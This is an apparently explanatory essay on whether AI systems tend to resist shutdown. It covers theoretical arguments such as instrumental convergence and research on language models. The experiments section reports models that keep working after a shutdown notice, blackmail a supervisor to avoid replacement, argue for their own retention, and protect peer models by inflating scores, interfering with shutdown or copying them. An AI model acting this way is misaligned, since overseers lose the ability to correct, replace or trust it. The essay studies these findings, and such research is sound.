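A small example shows how the proof works. A robot stands at a fork in a corridor. The left path leads to its off switch, and the right path leads to a hall with four rooms. The robot stays forever wherever it ends up, so there are five end states, one for being off and one for each room. It maximizes its long-run average reward, so rewards along the way don't count. We don't know the robot's goal, so we draw a reward for each end state independently from the same distribution. Each end state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best for one reward function in five, and going right is best for the other four.

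The same result follows from swapping rewards. A reward function that favours shutdown might assign 0.9 to being off and 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 to the rooms. Swapping the 0.9 with each of the other numbers in turn produces four reward functions that favour a room. With a thousand rooms, shutdown would be best for one reward function in 1,001.

Turner and colleagues also define an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over possible reward functions:

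POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward the agent would get from state s if it acted as well as possible. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer affect. E is the average over reward functions, and the factor in front puts the result on the same scale as a single reward. If rewards are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, being off has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, while standing in the hall has a power of 4/5, the average of the highest of four draws. Going right therefore seeks power in this technical sense, although the robot is only keeping its options open.

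The result depends on how far ahead the robot looks. If it cares only about the next step, it compares the reward for being off with the reward for standing in the hall. Either is equally likely to be higher, so the robot has no tendency to avoid shutdown.

Turner and colleagues' theorem describes optimal behaviour and does not predict what a trained system will do. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which extends these results, notes that even superhuman learned behaviour is rarely optimal in complex environments. Turner later warned against treating a reward function as the goal of the system it trains.

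"Most reward functions" also doesn't mean most of the reward functions people would choose. An engineer who wants a robot to stop on request won't choose its rewards at random. Turner thinks LeCun and Zador had a good point, since people choose the objective and could choose one that doesn't favour seeking power.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended the result to trained systems. They assumed that training settles how a system behaves in the situations it has met, and that every reward function consistent with this behaviour is equally likely. The argument from swapping rewards then also applies in new situations. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects the assumption. Someone who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time still knows not to steal it. She could also kill it or use it to scare children, but these extra options hardly make her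 less likely to walk away. Thorstad argues that current AI systems also learn general features of situations, so one that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one. By the same reasoning, if training had taught a system to honour shutdown requests, the system would probably honour them in unfamiliar situations too.

### Whether a useful thing is worth pursuing

Bostrom inferred that because survival would help with most goals, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue it. Gallow replies in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire would also help with many goals, but most of us don't try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. An agent's other values can also stop it from pursuing something useful. Thorstad (2026) says in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't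 rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

Gallow then tests the inference with an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. In any one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour one act and infinitely many favour the other. Gallow concludes that we should not think Sia more likely than not to choose the act that promotes her survival. Gallow also assumes that Sia can have desires about worlds in which she no longer exists, such as a desire for a forest to stay standing.

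Gallow finds that Sia would be biased towards acts that leave less to chance, keep her desires unchanged, and give her more choices later. "Biased" means only that she would be more likely to choose such an act than if she picked at random. With five options, a probability of 0.21 would count as a bias, because picking at random gives each option a probability of 0.20.

The bias towards later choices resembles Turner's theorem, because going right gives the robot four rooms to choose from. Gallow insists that it isn't a bias towards survival. A robot could survive locked in a cupboard with nothing to decide. But a robot that is off usually has no further choices, so this bias would often favour staying on. Looking only at one-off choices misses this, because survival is mostly useful for what an agent can do afterwards.

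Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of instrumental convergence. He imagines an agent making a sequence of choices, with goals so unknown to us that every final outcome is equally likely to be the one it wants. He finds that power is useful in general, but that we often can't say which option gives more of it without knowing the agent's goals. For instance, whether a spare battery or a storeroom key gives a robot more power depends on what the robot wants to do. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Shutdown also looks like one of the easier cases to judge, because it usually takes away the agent's remaining choices.

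These results all assume we don't know an agent's goals, but people usually know something about the machines they build. Gallow grants that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want something random. Shutdown is no less of a problem when we know the task, because most tasks people give machines require the machine to be running. We know the coffee robot's goal, so we can work out whether shutdown would serve it, and it matters little how many other possible goals shutdown would serve.

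### Asking the robot to stop

Equal rewards for shutdown and coffee removed the coffee robot's incentive to resist shutdown, but a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley suggests that this solution is fragile. In Thornley's model, which Thorstad sets out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, an agent can prevent someone from pressing its shutdown button, leave the button alone, or press it itself. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about the outcome, not about whether it interfered with the button. The agent will then prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen while it stays on, and press the button itself if it prefers what it expects after shutdown. Unless it is exactly indifferent between the two, it has a reason to interfere.

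The coffee robot has a little more leeway because interfering costs it something. If shutdown earns a reward of v, its options are worth:

- Preventing shutdown: 0.95
- Leaving the switch alone: 0.8 + 0.2v
- Pressing the switch itself: v − 0.05

Leaving the switch alone is best if v is between 0.75 and about 1.06. If the penalty for interfering were only 0.01, v would have to be between 0.95 and about 1.01. As a robot gets better at interfering, its designers have less room for error.

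Thorstad doesn't dispute the proof, but he thinks it leaves out what happens when someone asks the agent to shut down. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, the dog prefers to eat it until Thorstad tells him to drop it, and then he prefers to drop it. An artificial agent's preferences could also depend on whether someone has made a request. It might value doing what people ask, or treat the request as evidence that carrying on would be harmful.

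The second possibility works only if the robot cares about the harm. Suppose it also cares about the household's safety, and the owner's request convinces it that there is an even chance it is about to scald a child, an outcome it values at −10. Carrying on is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4.5, so it would rather shut down and get 0. A robot that cares only about coffee takes the same request as a sign that its owner is about to press the switch. If its estimate of that probability rises from 0.2 to 0.9, accepting the risk is worth only 0.1, while avoiding shutdown is still worth 0.95, so the request gives it a stronger reason to avoid shutdown.

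Thorstad accepts that some agents might not care what people want, but he thinks anyone who expects this of future systems has to argue for it. He gives the example of his dog, which doesn't always obey him but which he doesn't expect to eat him. The argument from instrumental convergence can't show that a system will care only about its task, because what a system cares about depends on its design and training.

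### Goals with conditions

Boudry proposes making every goal conditional on further instructions to stop machines from resisting shutdown. In the version of his essay published by Human Progress, he adds that a machine should pursue its goal only while it is running, and that designers might include a clause that sets the machine's reward to zero if it resists shutdown or reprogramming.

His example of a chess engine that doesn't resist a reboot just before checkmate is weaker than it looks. An ordinary chess engine's model includes the board and the pieces but not the power supply, so it is like the robot in the last row of the table. The example doesn't show what an engine would do if its model included its power supply.

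A discussion of the essay in the Human Progress newsletter gives a better example. One participant argued that an intelligent drone ordered to find its target and blow itself up would have no instinct for self-preservation. Another replied that the drone would preserve itself until it reached the target, because it couldn't carry out its orders if it exploded on the way. Both seem right, since the drone would have a reason to dodge bullets until it arrived even though it has no survival drive.

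Boudry's conditions can work in the coffee example. If the robot counts only the futures in which it is running, ignoring the switch is worth 1 and avoiding shutdown is worth 0.95, so it ignores the switch. But this rule can also give it a reason to seek shutdown. If there were a 30% chance that the coffee machine was broken, the robot would succeed in 70% of the futures in which it kept running. If it got itself switched off whenever it found the machine broken, it would succeed in all the futures that counted.

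The clause against resistance works if avoiding shutdown brings a reward of 0, because accepting the risk is worth 0.8. But it has a different weakness, which is that the designers have to decide what counts as resistance. Barricading the door clearly counts, but it is harder to say whether a robot is resisting when it takes the back stairs because its owner is standing near the front ones.

A related approach has had some success. According to Thorstad, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to have preferences only between futures of the same length, so that they wouldn't try to extend their lives. The agents moved around small grids collecting coins and could press a button to delay shutdown. They learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had, without favouring a longer or shorter time.

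Thorstad objects that neutral agents are less useful. In his example, an agent can collect a second coin if it delays shutdown. An ordinary agent will often learn to do this, while a fully neutral one delays shutdown only half the time, even if delaying would let it collect a thousand coins. Whether this loss of usefulness is acceptable depends on how likely the ordinary agent is to delay shutdown when its owner needs it to stop.

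Boudry calls it foolish to build an AI that resists its makers' attempts to switch it off. Omohundro's prediction already made an exception for machines designed differently, so the two disagree more about what people will manage to build than about what is possible.

### Selection among machines

LeCun and Zador's argument assumed that AI systems don't evolve by natural selection. Dan Hendrycks, an AI risk researcher, has argued that they already do. Boudry and Friederich set out his case using the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, some must survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring must resemble their parents. Hendrycks thinks AI systems meet all three, since there are many different systems, some do better than others, and developers keep and copy the features of successful ones. Because natural selection usually produces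 selfish creatures, he expects it to produce selfish AIs.

This could produce a real survival drive. The first robot would then no longer be willing to stop just because a second one could take over the job.

Boudry and Friederich mostly reject Hendrycks's argument. They agree that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs do too, and breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by choosing which ones could reproduce. They think AI development is closer to domestication than to evolution in the wild, because developers decide which systems to build, copy and release. Companies also borrow ideas from each other and redesign systems from scratch, whereas natural selection works mostly through small inherited changes.

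Boudry and Friederich argue that competition doesn't have to change this. They use the example of airlines, which compete fiercely, yet flying has become safer because passengers and regulators demand safety. They grant that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has far more uses and its designers understand it less well. But they note that people bred animals successfully for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. They also say domestication doesn't guarantee safety, since people have bred some dogs to be vicious.

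An AI system might work out what its developers were selecting for and pretend to be obedient. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would do this to protect itself only if it were already somewhat selfish, so the pretence can't explain where the selfishness came from. They overlook instrumental self-preservation. A system with no survival drive could still have a reason to pretend if protecting itself helped it achieve its other goals.

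Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that self-preservation could evolve in AI systems that escape human control and copy themselves without supervision, as domestic animals go feral. If such systems competed for computing power and money over many generations, those that resisted shutdown would tend to leave more copies. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos imagined setting up such a competition deliberately, in a walled park where millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners reproduce.

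People might also accidentally select for machines that avoid shutdown. Darwin noted that breeders often change animals in ways they don't intend, by keeping the ones they like best. Suppose a company tests a thousand coffee robots in offices where people switch off one robot in five on its way back with the coffee. Robots that happen to avoid people near the switch deliver coffee on every trip, while the others deliver it on 80% of trips. If the company copies the robots with the best delivery records, it will fill its next generation with robots that avoid being switched off. It could prevent this by also checking how the robots behave when someone tries to stop them. If it doesn't, the robots may keep avoiding the switch even when nobody wants coffee, because the company never selected them for stopping when the work was done.

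## Experiments on self-preservation in language models

Suppose an office asks a language model to sort a year's invoices, then announces halfway through that it is going to shut the model down. If the model gets around the shutdown and goes on sorting, there are at least four possible explanations:

- It has a *survival drive*, so it would have resisted even with no invoices left to sort.
- It shows *instrumental self-preservation*, like the coffee robot, and resisted only so that it could finish the invoices.
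- It is *imitating human text*. Its training data is full of characters, human and artificial, who fight for their lives, and it is continuing a familiar story.
- It is *confused about its instructions*. It may think the office would rather have the invoices, or that the announcement is part of the exercise.

All four explanations predict what the office saw. An experiment can help us choose between them only if it compares situations where their predictions differ. More than one may also be true of the same model.

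### Shutdown in the middle of a task

In *Shutdown resistance in large language models*, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 leading models a list of maths problems. According to Thorstad's detailed review, each model had to request the problems one at a time, and partway through it was told that its next request would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

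An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When the researchers told the model to comply even if this interrupted its task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its resistance fell to 2% when they said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

For o3 and GPT-5, these results count against a strong survival drive, which a one-sentence instruction probably wouldn't remove. They don't show whether the models were confused or were protecting their task. A model with a goal of finishing the problems and a stronger goal of following clear orders would behave just like one that had misunderstood what the researchers wanted. Confusion is a weaker explanation for Grok 4, because it usually kept resisting after the researchers had told it what to do if the instructions conflicted.

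Thorstad doesn't find the original rates surprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He also doubts that the experiment tells us much about dangerous situations, because nobody is harmed if a model keeps solving maths problems, and we can't infer from this that it would also resist shutdown when continuing would be catastrophic. He adds that this is one study of one task, and that most of the resistance that remained despite the instructions came from Grok 4, which other researchers already considered unusually risky.

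### Whether the models misunderstood

Two Google DeepMind researchers, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, tested the confusion explanation directly. They rebuilt the experiment and ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition:

| What the researchers told the model | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
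| It might get a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

The 7% figure makes the model look more defiant than it was. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model's next step was the request that would shut it down, so trying to hand in its answers early counted as a failure. Schlatter and colleagues, by contrast, counted only successful resistance.

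The model's written reasoning also suggests confusion. The possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge came up in 33% of the non-compliant runs without an advance warning, and in 89% of the smaller number with one. In the discussion below the article, one of the researchers compared this to an escape room, where a player who hears that taking a key will end the game early may well assume that the announcement is part of the puzzle. A reader thought the warning was clear enough, since someone told before a maths quiz to let anyone who came in take their pen wouldn't normally hide it.

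The last condition is like switching off the coffee robot after it has delivered the coffee. Gemini never resisted in 1,000 runs, so its true rate of resistance here is probably below about 0.3%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 of their runs in this condition, and in all 500 with each version of the clarified instructions.

This is good evidence against a strong survival drive in these three models. Rajamanoharan and Nanda acknowledge that the models may have a mild preference for staying on, which a clear request overrides. They didn't report a test of Grok 4, whose behavior had been the hardest to explain by confusion. Their clarified wording also worked better than Schlatter and colleagues' wording in their own set-up, so small differences in phrasing matter a lot here.

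Another reader objected to the diagnosis of "ambiguity", arguing that the model is following the logic of instrumental convergence and that explicit instructions outweigh it only for now. One of the researchers accepted that the model might reason this way about its current task, but distinguished this from a general tendency to preserve itself, learned in training. If a model takes its goal from the prompt, people can add that shutdown comes first, but that might not work if the model brings its own goal to every conversation. The reader replied that a model could work out the value of staying on anew in each conversation, and the risk would be about the same.

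### Facing replacement

*Agentic misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) tested 16 models in fictional companies. In the version Thorstad describes, Anthropic's Claude 4 could read emails implying that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

They also ran a version in which the models had no explicit goal and the planned replacement had the same goals as the model. According to an extract that a reader posted below Rajamanoharan and Nanda's article, most models still resorted to blackmail. The coffee robot's reason for resisting shutdown can't explain this result, because a successor with the same goals would still fetch the coffee. A conflict between a task and a shutdown order can't explain it either, because nobody had given the models a task that shutdown would interrupt.

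A survival drive would explain this resistance, and some models wrote that self-preservation was critical. Others argued that shutting them down must be bad for the company because they had been good for it. One wrote that nobody could verify that its replacement had the same goals. That concern would make its resistance instrumental after all. Lynch and colleagues suspected a combination of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests, and suspicion of the set-up.

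Imitation is at least as plausible an explanation for the blackmail as self-preservation. A threatened character with a deadline and a damaging secret about his enemy could come from a thriller, and most readers would expect him to use the secret. A model that had learned how such stories go could resort to blackmail without any stake in its own survival.

Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that a Google DeepMind team later traced earlier findings of blackmail and shutdown avoidance largely to prompts that stressed how important the user's goal was. Without such language, the risk dropped to almost nothing, and the prompts that businesses use almost never included it. This supports the view that self-preservation is instrumental, because the models resisted when their task seemed to matter most. The finding is hard to reconcile with the blackmail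 by models that had no explicit goal, unless the two teams' models or scenarios differed in some other important way.

### Judging one's own replacement

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for inconsistent answers instead of resistance. They gave 23 models the test scores of an old system and a slightly better new one, and asked whether a company should switch. Each model judged the same scores twice, once as the old system facing replacement and once as the proposed replacement.

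Suppose the old system scores 80% and the new one 82%. There is nothing wrong with thinking that two points don't justify the trouble of switching, or that they do. But a model that says "keep the old one" when it is the old one, and "switch" when it is the new one, is letting its role decide. The *self-preservation rate* is the share of 1,000 scenarios in which a model does this:

| Model | Self-preservation rate |
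|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 77.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% |

The rate was above 40% for 13 of the 23 models. Biased models playing the old system often cited integration costs or operational risks that weren't in the prompt, then dismissed the same costs when they played the new one. The bias was strongest when the new system was less than two percentage points better, which made the choice more debatable.

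A model that chose at random would have a self-preservation rate of 25%, but it would also make the opposite mistake, arguing against itself in both roles, 25% of the time. Of the six models with full results, five made the opposite mistake in 1% of scenarios or fewer, so their bias wasn't random. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made it in 23.7% of scenarios. In another test with real benchmark results, it agreed to let nearly any challenger replace it, including some with lower scores. Its low self-preservation rate may therefore reflect deference more than good judgment.

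Migliarini and colleagues also asked models to compare the systems as an outside judge. The small model Qwen3-8B agreed with the verdict it had given as a judge about 80% of the time when it played the new system, but about 20% of the time when it played the old one. Most of its inconsistency therefore came from resisting replacement, not from exaggerating its merits as the new system.

Changing the prompt strongly affected another model, Qwen3-30B. Its rate was 76.6% in the original test, 67.9% when the new system was a fine-tuned version of the old one, and 32.1% when the prompt included an instruction to accept replacement. For the version that reasons before answering, these rates were 33.2%, 16.7% and 3.2%, though its results varied a lot between runs. In some models, the bias persisted even when the old system was a known security risk.

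The researchers say that the rate doesn't reveal a model's motives. Confusion about a task and instrumental self-preservation are both poor explanations, because the model has no unfinished work. But the test doesn't distinguish a survival drive from role-play. The prompt casts the model as the old system and asks if the company should keep "you", and a person reading that role aloud might defend the old system too. The neutral judge isn't assigned a side, so a better control would cast the model as a salesperson for the old system. If it defended the system just as stubbornly, the bias would be a habit of arguing for whichever side it is given.

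Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 85.6% without reasoning to 41.6% with it. This makes a strong survival drive less likely, since a model with such a drive would presumably use the extra reasoning to find better arguments for staying. Some models may have behaved better because they recognized the test, but when the researchers suppressed the internal signal for this in two models, the bias didn't increase.

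### Protecting another model

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues studied models whose own survival was not at stake. They asked one model to grade a second model's work or manage the files that contained that model. If the first model did its job honestly, the second would be shut down. They did not tell the first model to protect its peer, only how the two had worked together in the past.

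All eight models tested sometimes protected the peer by inflating its scores, interfering with its shutdown or saving a copy of it. Some behaved better when they thought people were watching. The models protected even uncooperative peers, but they protected cooperative ones more often. Kahn reports that in 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash interfered with the shutdown of a peer it had worked well with. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused openly, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that its peer deserved an appeal.

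The first model wasn't in danger, so a survival drive doesn't explain this. Protecting the peer also didn't help the model with its assigned task, since it required doing the task badly. Potter's team suggested several other causes, including role-play, patterns in the training data, and safety training that had given the models too broad an idea of harm. Fortune (2026) quotes their suggestion of "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents".

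*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, supports that suggestion. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad score. The four models tested this way protected the human about as much as the AI, so loyalty among machines is probably not the cause. People write a lot about not getting colleagues fired, and a model could have learned the attitude from that writing and applied it to AI peers.

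The replication confirmed that models generally protect good peers more than bad ones, but the exact rates are unreliable. Gemini 3 Flash's results differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points. When the original team retested the model with the same set-up, their results also differed from their published ones.

Having a peer also changed how models treated their own shutdown. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Pro resisted shutdown in 1% of trials when it was alone and 31% when it had a peer. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* reports a larger difference in a separate experiment with four models. GPT-4o's rate of resistance rose from 1% to 43%, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 2% to 83%.

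The low rates without a peer suggest that these models have at most a weak survival drive. The increase with a peer could be instrumental, with the models preserving themselves to serve a goal that nobody assigned. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, reasoned that if it were gone, its peer would "lose its partner". A loyal character in a film would say something similar, so the models could have learned this behaviour by imitation even if they now treat survival as a means to an end.

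### Teaching a model to preserve itself

Researchers can test whether text alone is enough to produce self-preserving behaviour by training a model on it. De la Fuente and Conmy (July 2026) did this with Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They fine-tuned it on single questions and answers in which an assistant treats its continued operation as worth preserving. When asked if it is alive, for example, the assistant says that it isn't biologically alive, but that shutting it down would lose unfinished work and what it has learned about its users.

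The experiment compared three versions of the training answers. GPT-4.1 wrote the first version from a description of the trait. For the second, it rewrote those answers to make the assistant's own reasons for continuing more explicit. The third kept the practical recommendations from the rewritten answers but removed the assistant's personal stake. An automated auditor then held conversations of up to eight turns with each trained model in 36 new scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar threats, and a judge scored the model's self-preservation from 1 to 10.

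The rewritten answers, which gave the most explicit first-person reasons, produced the strongest self-preservation. In one scenario, a university help desk was moving its accounts to a new system, and a user repeatedly asked the model for a short incident note. The model continued to recommend that the university keep it available during the move. The judge scored this 8 out of 10 because the model clearly advocated for itself but did not refuse or deceive.

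A model can therefore acquire self-preserving behaviour from written examples, without natural selection or a prior long-term goal that survival would serve. This makes imitation a more credible explanation of such behaviour in other models, but it doesn't show that they acquired it this way. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of first-person reasons, because even the third set of answers recommended keeping the assistant and mentioned practical losses. In a simpler experiment by the same researchers, training on answers that began with an irrelevant sentence produced much of the effect of training on answers that began with a reason, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

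The trained model's arguments also show that a model's stated reasons are weak evidence of its motives. The arguments mentioned unfinished work, as an instrumentally motivated system's would, but the model had learned them from examples.

Training data can have this effect without mentioning survival so openly. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, searched for ordinary-looking datasets that would cause one of eight unexpected behaviours, including resistance to shutdown, and found 6,575 across the eight. Machine learning researchers who read a sample of the datasets picked the resulting behaviour 63% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Because Ye and colleagues were looking for such datasets, their result doesn't show how often developers use one by accident.

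De la Fuente and Conmy studied a larger Qwen model that other researchers had trained to answer in the spirit of a philosophy of impermanence. That training reduced self-interested misbehaviour in simulated tests, but later training on harmless, unrelated material could erase the improvement. A developer who removes self-preservation from a model would therefore need to test for it again after every round of training.

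### How far the evidence reaches

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, by Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (October 2026), covers 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control. They checked whether each study measured the property it was meant to measure, covered the whole of that property, and would apply outside the laboratory. They rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", the same rating they gave loss of control overall.

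"Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability that models have the property. Uuk and colleagues found signs of self-preservation, but only in a few studies or narrow experiments, and none of the 19 studies did well on whether its results would apply in real use. They also warn that they chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results over null results.

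The assessment covers models available up to mid-2025. The role-swap and peer experiments used some newer models but have the same weakness, since their companies and shutdowns were fictional. Uuk and colleagues point out that this may be impossible to fix for the most dangerous properties, because a fully realistic test could itself cause the harm. A realistic test of shutdown in the middle of a task seems much easier, since an office can really switch off a model while it is sorting invoices.

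### Separating the four explanations

A better experiment would vary the reasons to resist shutdown one at a time and keep everything else the same. The task should be dull, like sorting invoices. Researchers should train some models to have the goal of finishing it instead of putting the goal in the prompt, as a reader suggested in the discussion of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's article. Otherwise, a clear shutdown instruction could remove both the confusion and the goal, and researchers couldn't tell which had caused the resistance.

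With a trained-in goal that is strong enough to compete with instructions, the explanations make different predictions:

| Situation | Survival drive | Instrumental self-preservation | Imitation | Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished task, unclear priority | Resists | Resists | Depends on the story | Resists |
| Unfinished task, shutdown clearly comes first | Resists | Resists | Depends on the story | Complies |
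| Unfinished task, a successor will finish it | Resists | Complies | Depends on the story | Mostly complies |
| Finished task | Resists | Complies | Depends on the story | Complies |

To test for imitation, the researchers would write each situation in different styles, which might include a routine maintenance notice and a tense email exchange with a countdown to the model's deletion. The facts about the task and the shutdown would stay the same, so a large difference in the model's behavior between versions would suggest that it was imitating how such stories usually go.

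Researchers could also threaten to shut down a separate program that the model needs for its task. A model whose only goal was to finish the task would protect both the program and itself, while one with only a survival drive would protect only itself. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) tested a tiny model on shutdowns of itself and of other processes. But the model only chose between two written answers, and the test was designed to change its choices, not explain them.

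Experiments also need enough runs to detect rare resistance. If a model resists after finishing its task in 2% of cases, there is a 36% chance that 50 runs would show no resistance (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). With 1,000 runs, the researchers would expect about 20 cases. They would also have to check the model's reasoning for signs that it suspected a test, because its behaviour in a suspected test is weak evidence of how it would act in a real situation.

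Repeating the experiment at several stages of training would help show where any resistance came from. The peer-preservation replication tried this with OLMo-3-7B, whose intermediate versions are public. The overall rate hardly changed during the later stages of training, but the earliest model had learned only to predict text and couldn't use the tools in the experiment. An invoice test that the model could answer in plain text would avoid this problem. If the earliest model already resisted, but only in the dramatic version of the test, imitation would be the likely source. If resistance appeared only after training on long tasks, and stopped when the invoices were done, the model would have learned to protect its work.

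## Conflict with human intentions without either trait

An office worried about shutdown might look for a model with no drive to survive and no self-awareness. John Searle and Margaret Boden thought every computer already lacks both, and they took this as a reason not to fear that machines will turn against people.

### Motives, needs and machines

Searle made his case in "What Your Computer Can't Know", which reviewed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in the October 9, 2014 issue of The New York Review of Books. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes the central passages. His argument goes roughly as follows:

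1. A superintelligent machine would set out on its own to destroy us only if it had a real motive for doing so.
2. A motive is real only if whoever has it is conscious.
3. Computers are not conscious.
4. Therefore we are in no real danger of superintelligent computers rising up "all by themselves".

Searle's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. To play chess, Kasparov had to be conscious that he was playing, and that a knight was threatening his queen. Deep Blue was conscious of nothing, so in Searle's view it didn't literally play chess. Its designers had only made it behave as if it had a psychology. Searle accepted that a conscious programmer could build robots to kill every human they recognized. According to Levine's *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Searle thinks computers endanger people only through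 misuse, as other tools do.

Boden (2018) argues in *Robot says: Whatever* that nothing matters to AI systems. She compares them to John Marcher, a character in a Henry James novella who is helpful and considerate to his friend May Bartram for years, although she never really matters to him. In passages that Taylor (2018) reprints in *Three rules for any article on AI*, Boden traces caring back to needs. A man queuing for rye bread may be hungry, or he may want to impress a guest or test the loaf for poison. His goals come from needs such as food, safety and respect, which in her view only living organisms have. The program AlphaGo felt no satisfaction when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

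Boden also thought that a computer's goals always come from some person's goals, so its makers, sellers and users are responsible for what it does. She accused Omohundro of assuming what he needed to prove, that AI systems could care about their own preservation, when he predicted that they would protect themselves. Harvey (2024) similarly argues that people have mostly built AI as a tool with no motivations of its own, so human users may be entirely to blame for a robot takeover, since "the robots could not care less".

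Marcher is an awkward example for Boden because he helped May Bartram for years even though she didn't matter to him. We therefore can't predict how someone will behave just from knowing that they don't care. If someone who doesn't care can be kind, they can presumably do harm as well.

### Danger without malice

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard replied to Searle within weeks. His *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014) argues that the danger of AI lies in its behaviour, whether or not it is conscious. Searle had written that a machine's behaviour is irrelevant if the machine lacks the right inner processes. He was discussing attempts to build an artificial brain, and the claim is sensible in that context. But a pedestrian in front of a self-driving car has good reason to care only about how the car behaves.

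Hibbard gives examples of dangers that involve no malice. A machine might delude itself about what it observes, as the coffee robot would if it held a photograph of a full cup in front of its camera. It might also alter whoever approves its work. For example, a robot that gets points when its owner looks pleased could earn them by drugging her.

Bostrom had anticipated Searle's objection. As MIRI points out, he calls his definition of superintelligence in *Superintelligence* "noncommittal regarding qualia" (the felt qualities of experience). He adds in a footnote that he thinks a machine could have genuine thoughts about things, but that this seems irrelevant to the book's concerns. Cannon's *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* quotes Bostrom's explanation that he defines intelligence as a skill because he wants to understand a machine's "causal impact".

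MIRI illustrates this with Deep Blue. Suppose you are trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue is moving a robotic knight that could crush you. You would want to know which positions Deep Blue tends to bring about and how good it is at doing so. Agreeing with Searle that Deep Blue isn't really playing chess wouldn't help you.

In a reply that MIRI also quotes, Russell explains how such a machine could do harm without wanting to. Suppose a system can affect *n* things but its objective depends on only *k* of them. In pursuing the objective, it will often push the others to extremes, including any that people care about. For example, the coffee robot might have an hour to divide between making coffee, at three minutes a cup, and mopping up what it spills. If it mops for *m* minutes, it makes

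cups = (60 − m) / 3

If the robot's score counts only cups, the best value of *m* is 0, and the robot makes 20 cups on a wet floor. Mopping for six minutes would have reduced the total by two cups that perhaps nobody wanted. The robot doesn't stop to mop because the twentieth cup adds as much to its score as the first.

One objection to Bostrom is that consciousness might affect what a machine can do. Vinding argues in *Consciousness* that nobody can be wise about ethics without knowing what suffering is like, so an unconscious machine couldn't outperform the best humans in practically every field. If he is right, such a machine wouldn't be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition. But it could still be far better than people at chemistry or hacking, and its lack of wisdom would hardly make it safer.

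A better reply for Searle and Boden is that Hibbard and Russell are describing accidents. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital made millions of trades in 45 minutes and lost the firm $440 million. MIRI uses this as an example of harm without malice, but nobody would say that the software had turned against the firm. A reader of *Meh bots* (2018), a blog post about Boden's lecture, similarly argued that programmers deal with unforeseen consequences all the time and that most mistakes just stop the software from working. Only a tiny fraction of the ways things could go wrong, on this view, involve a machine taking over the world.

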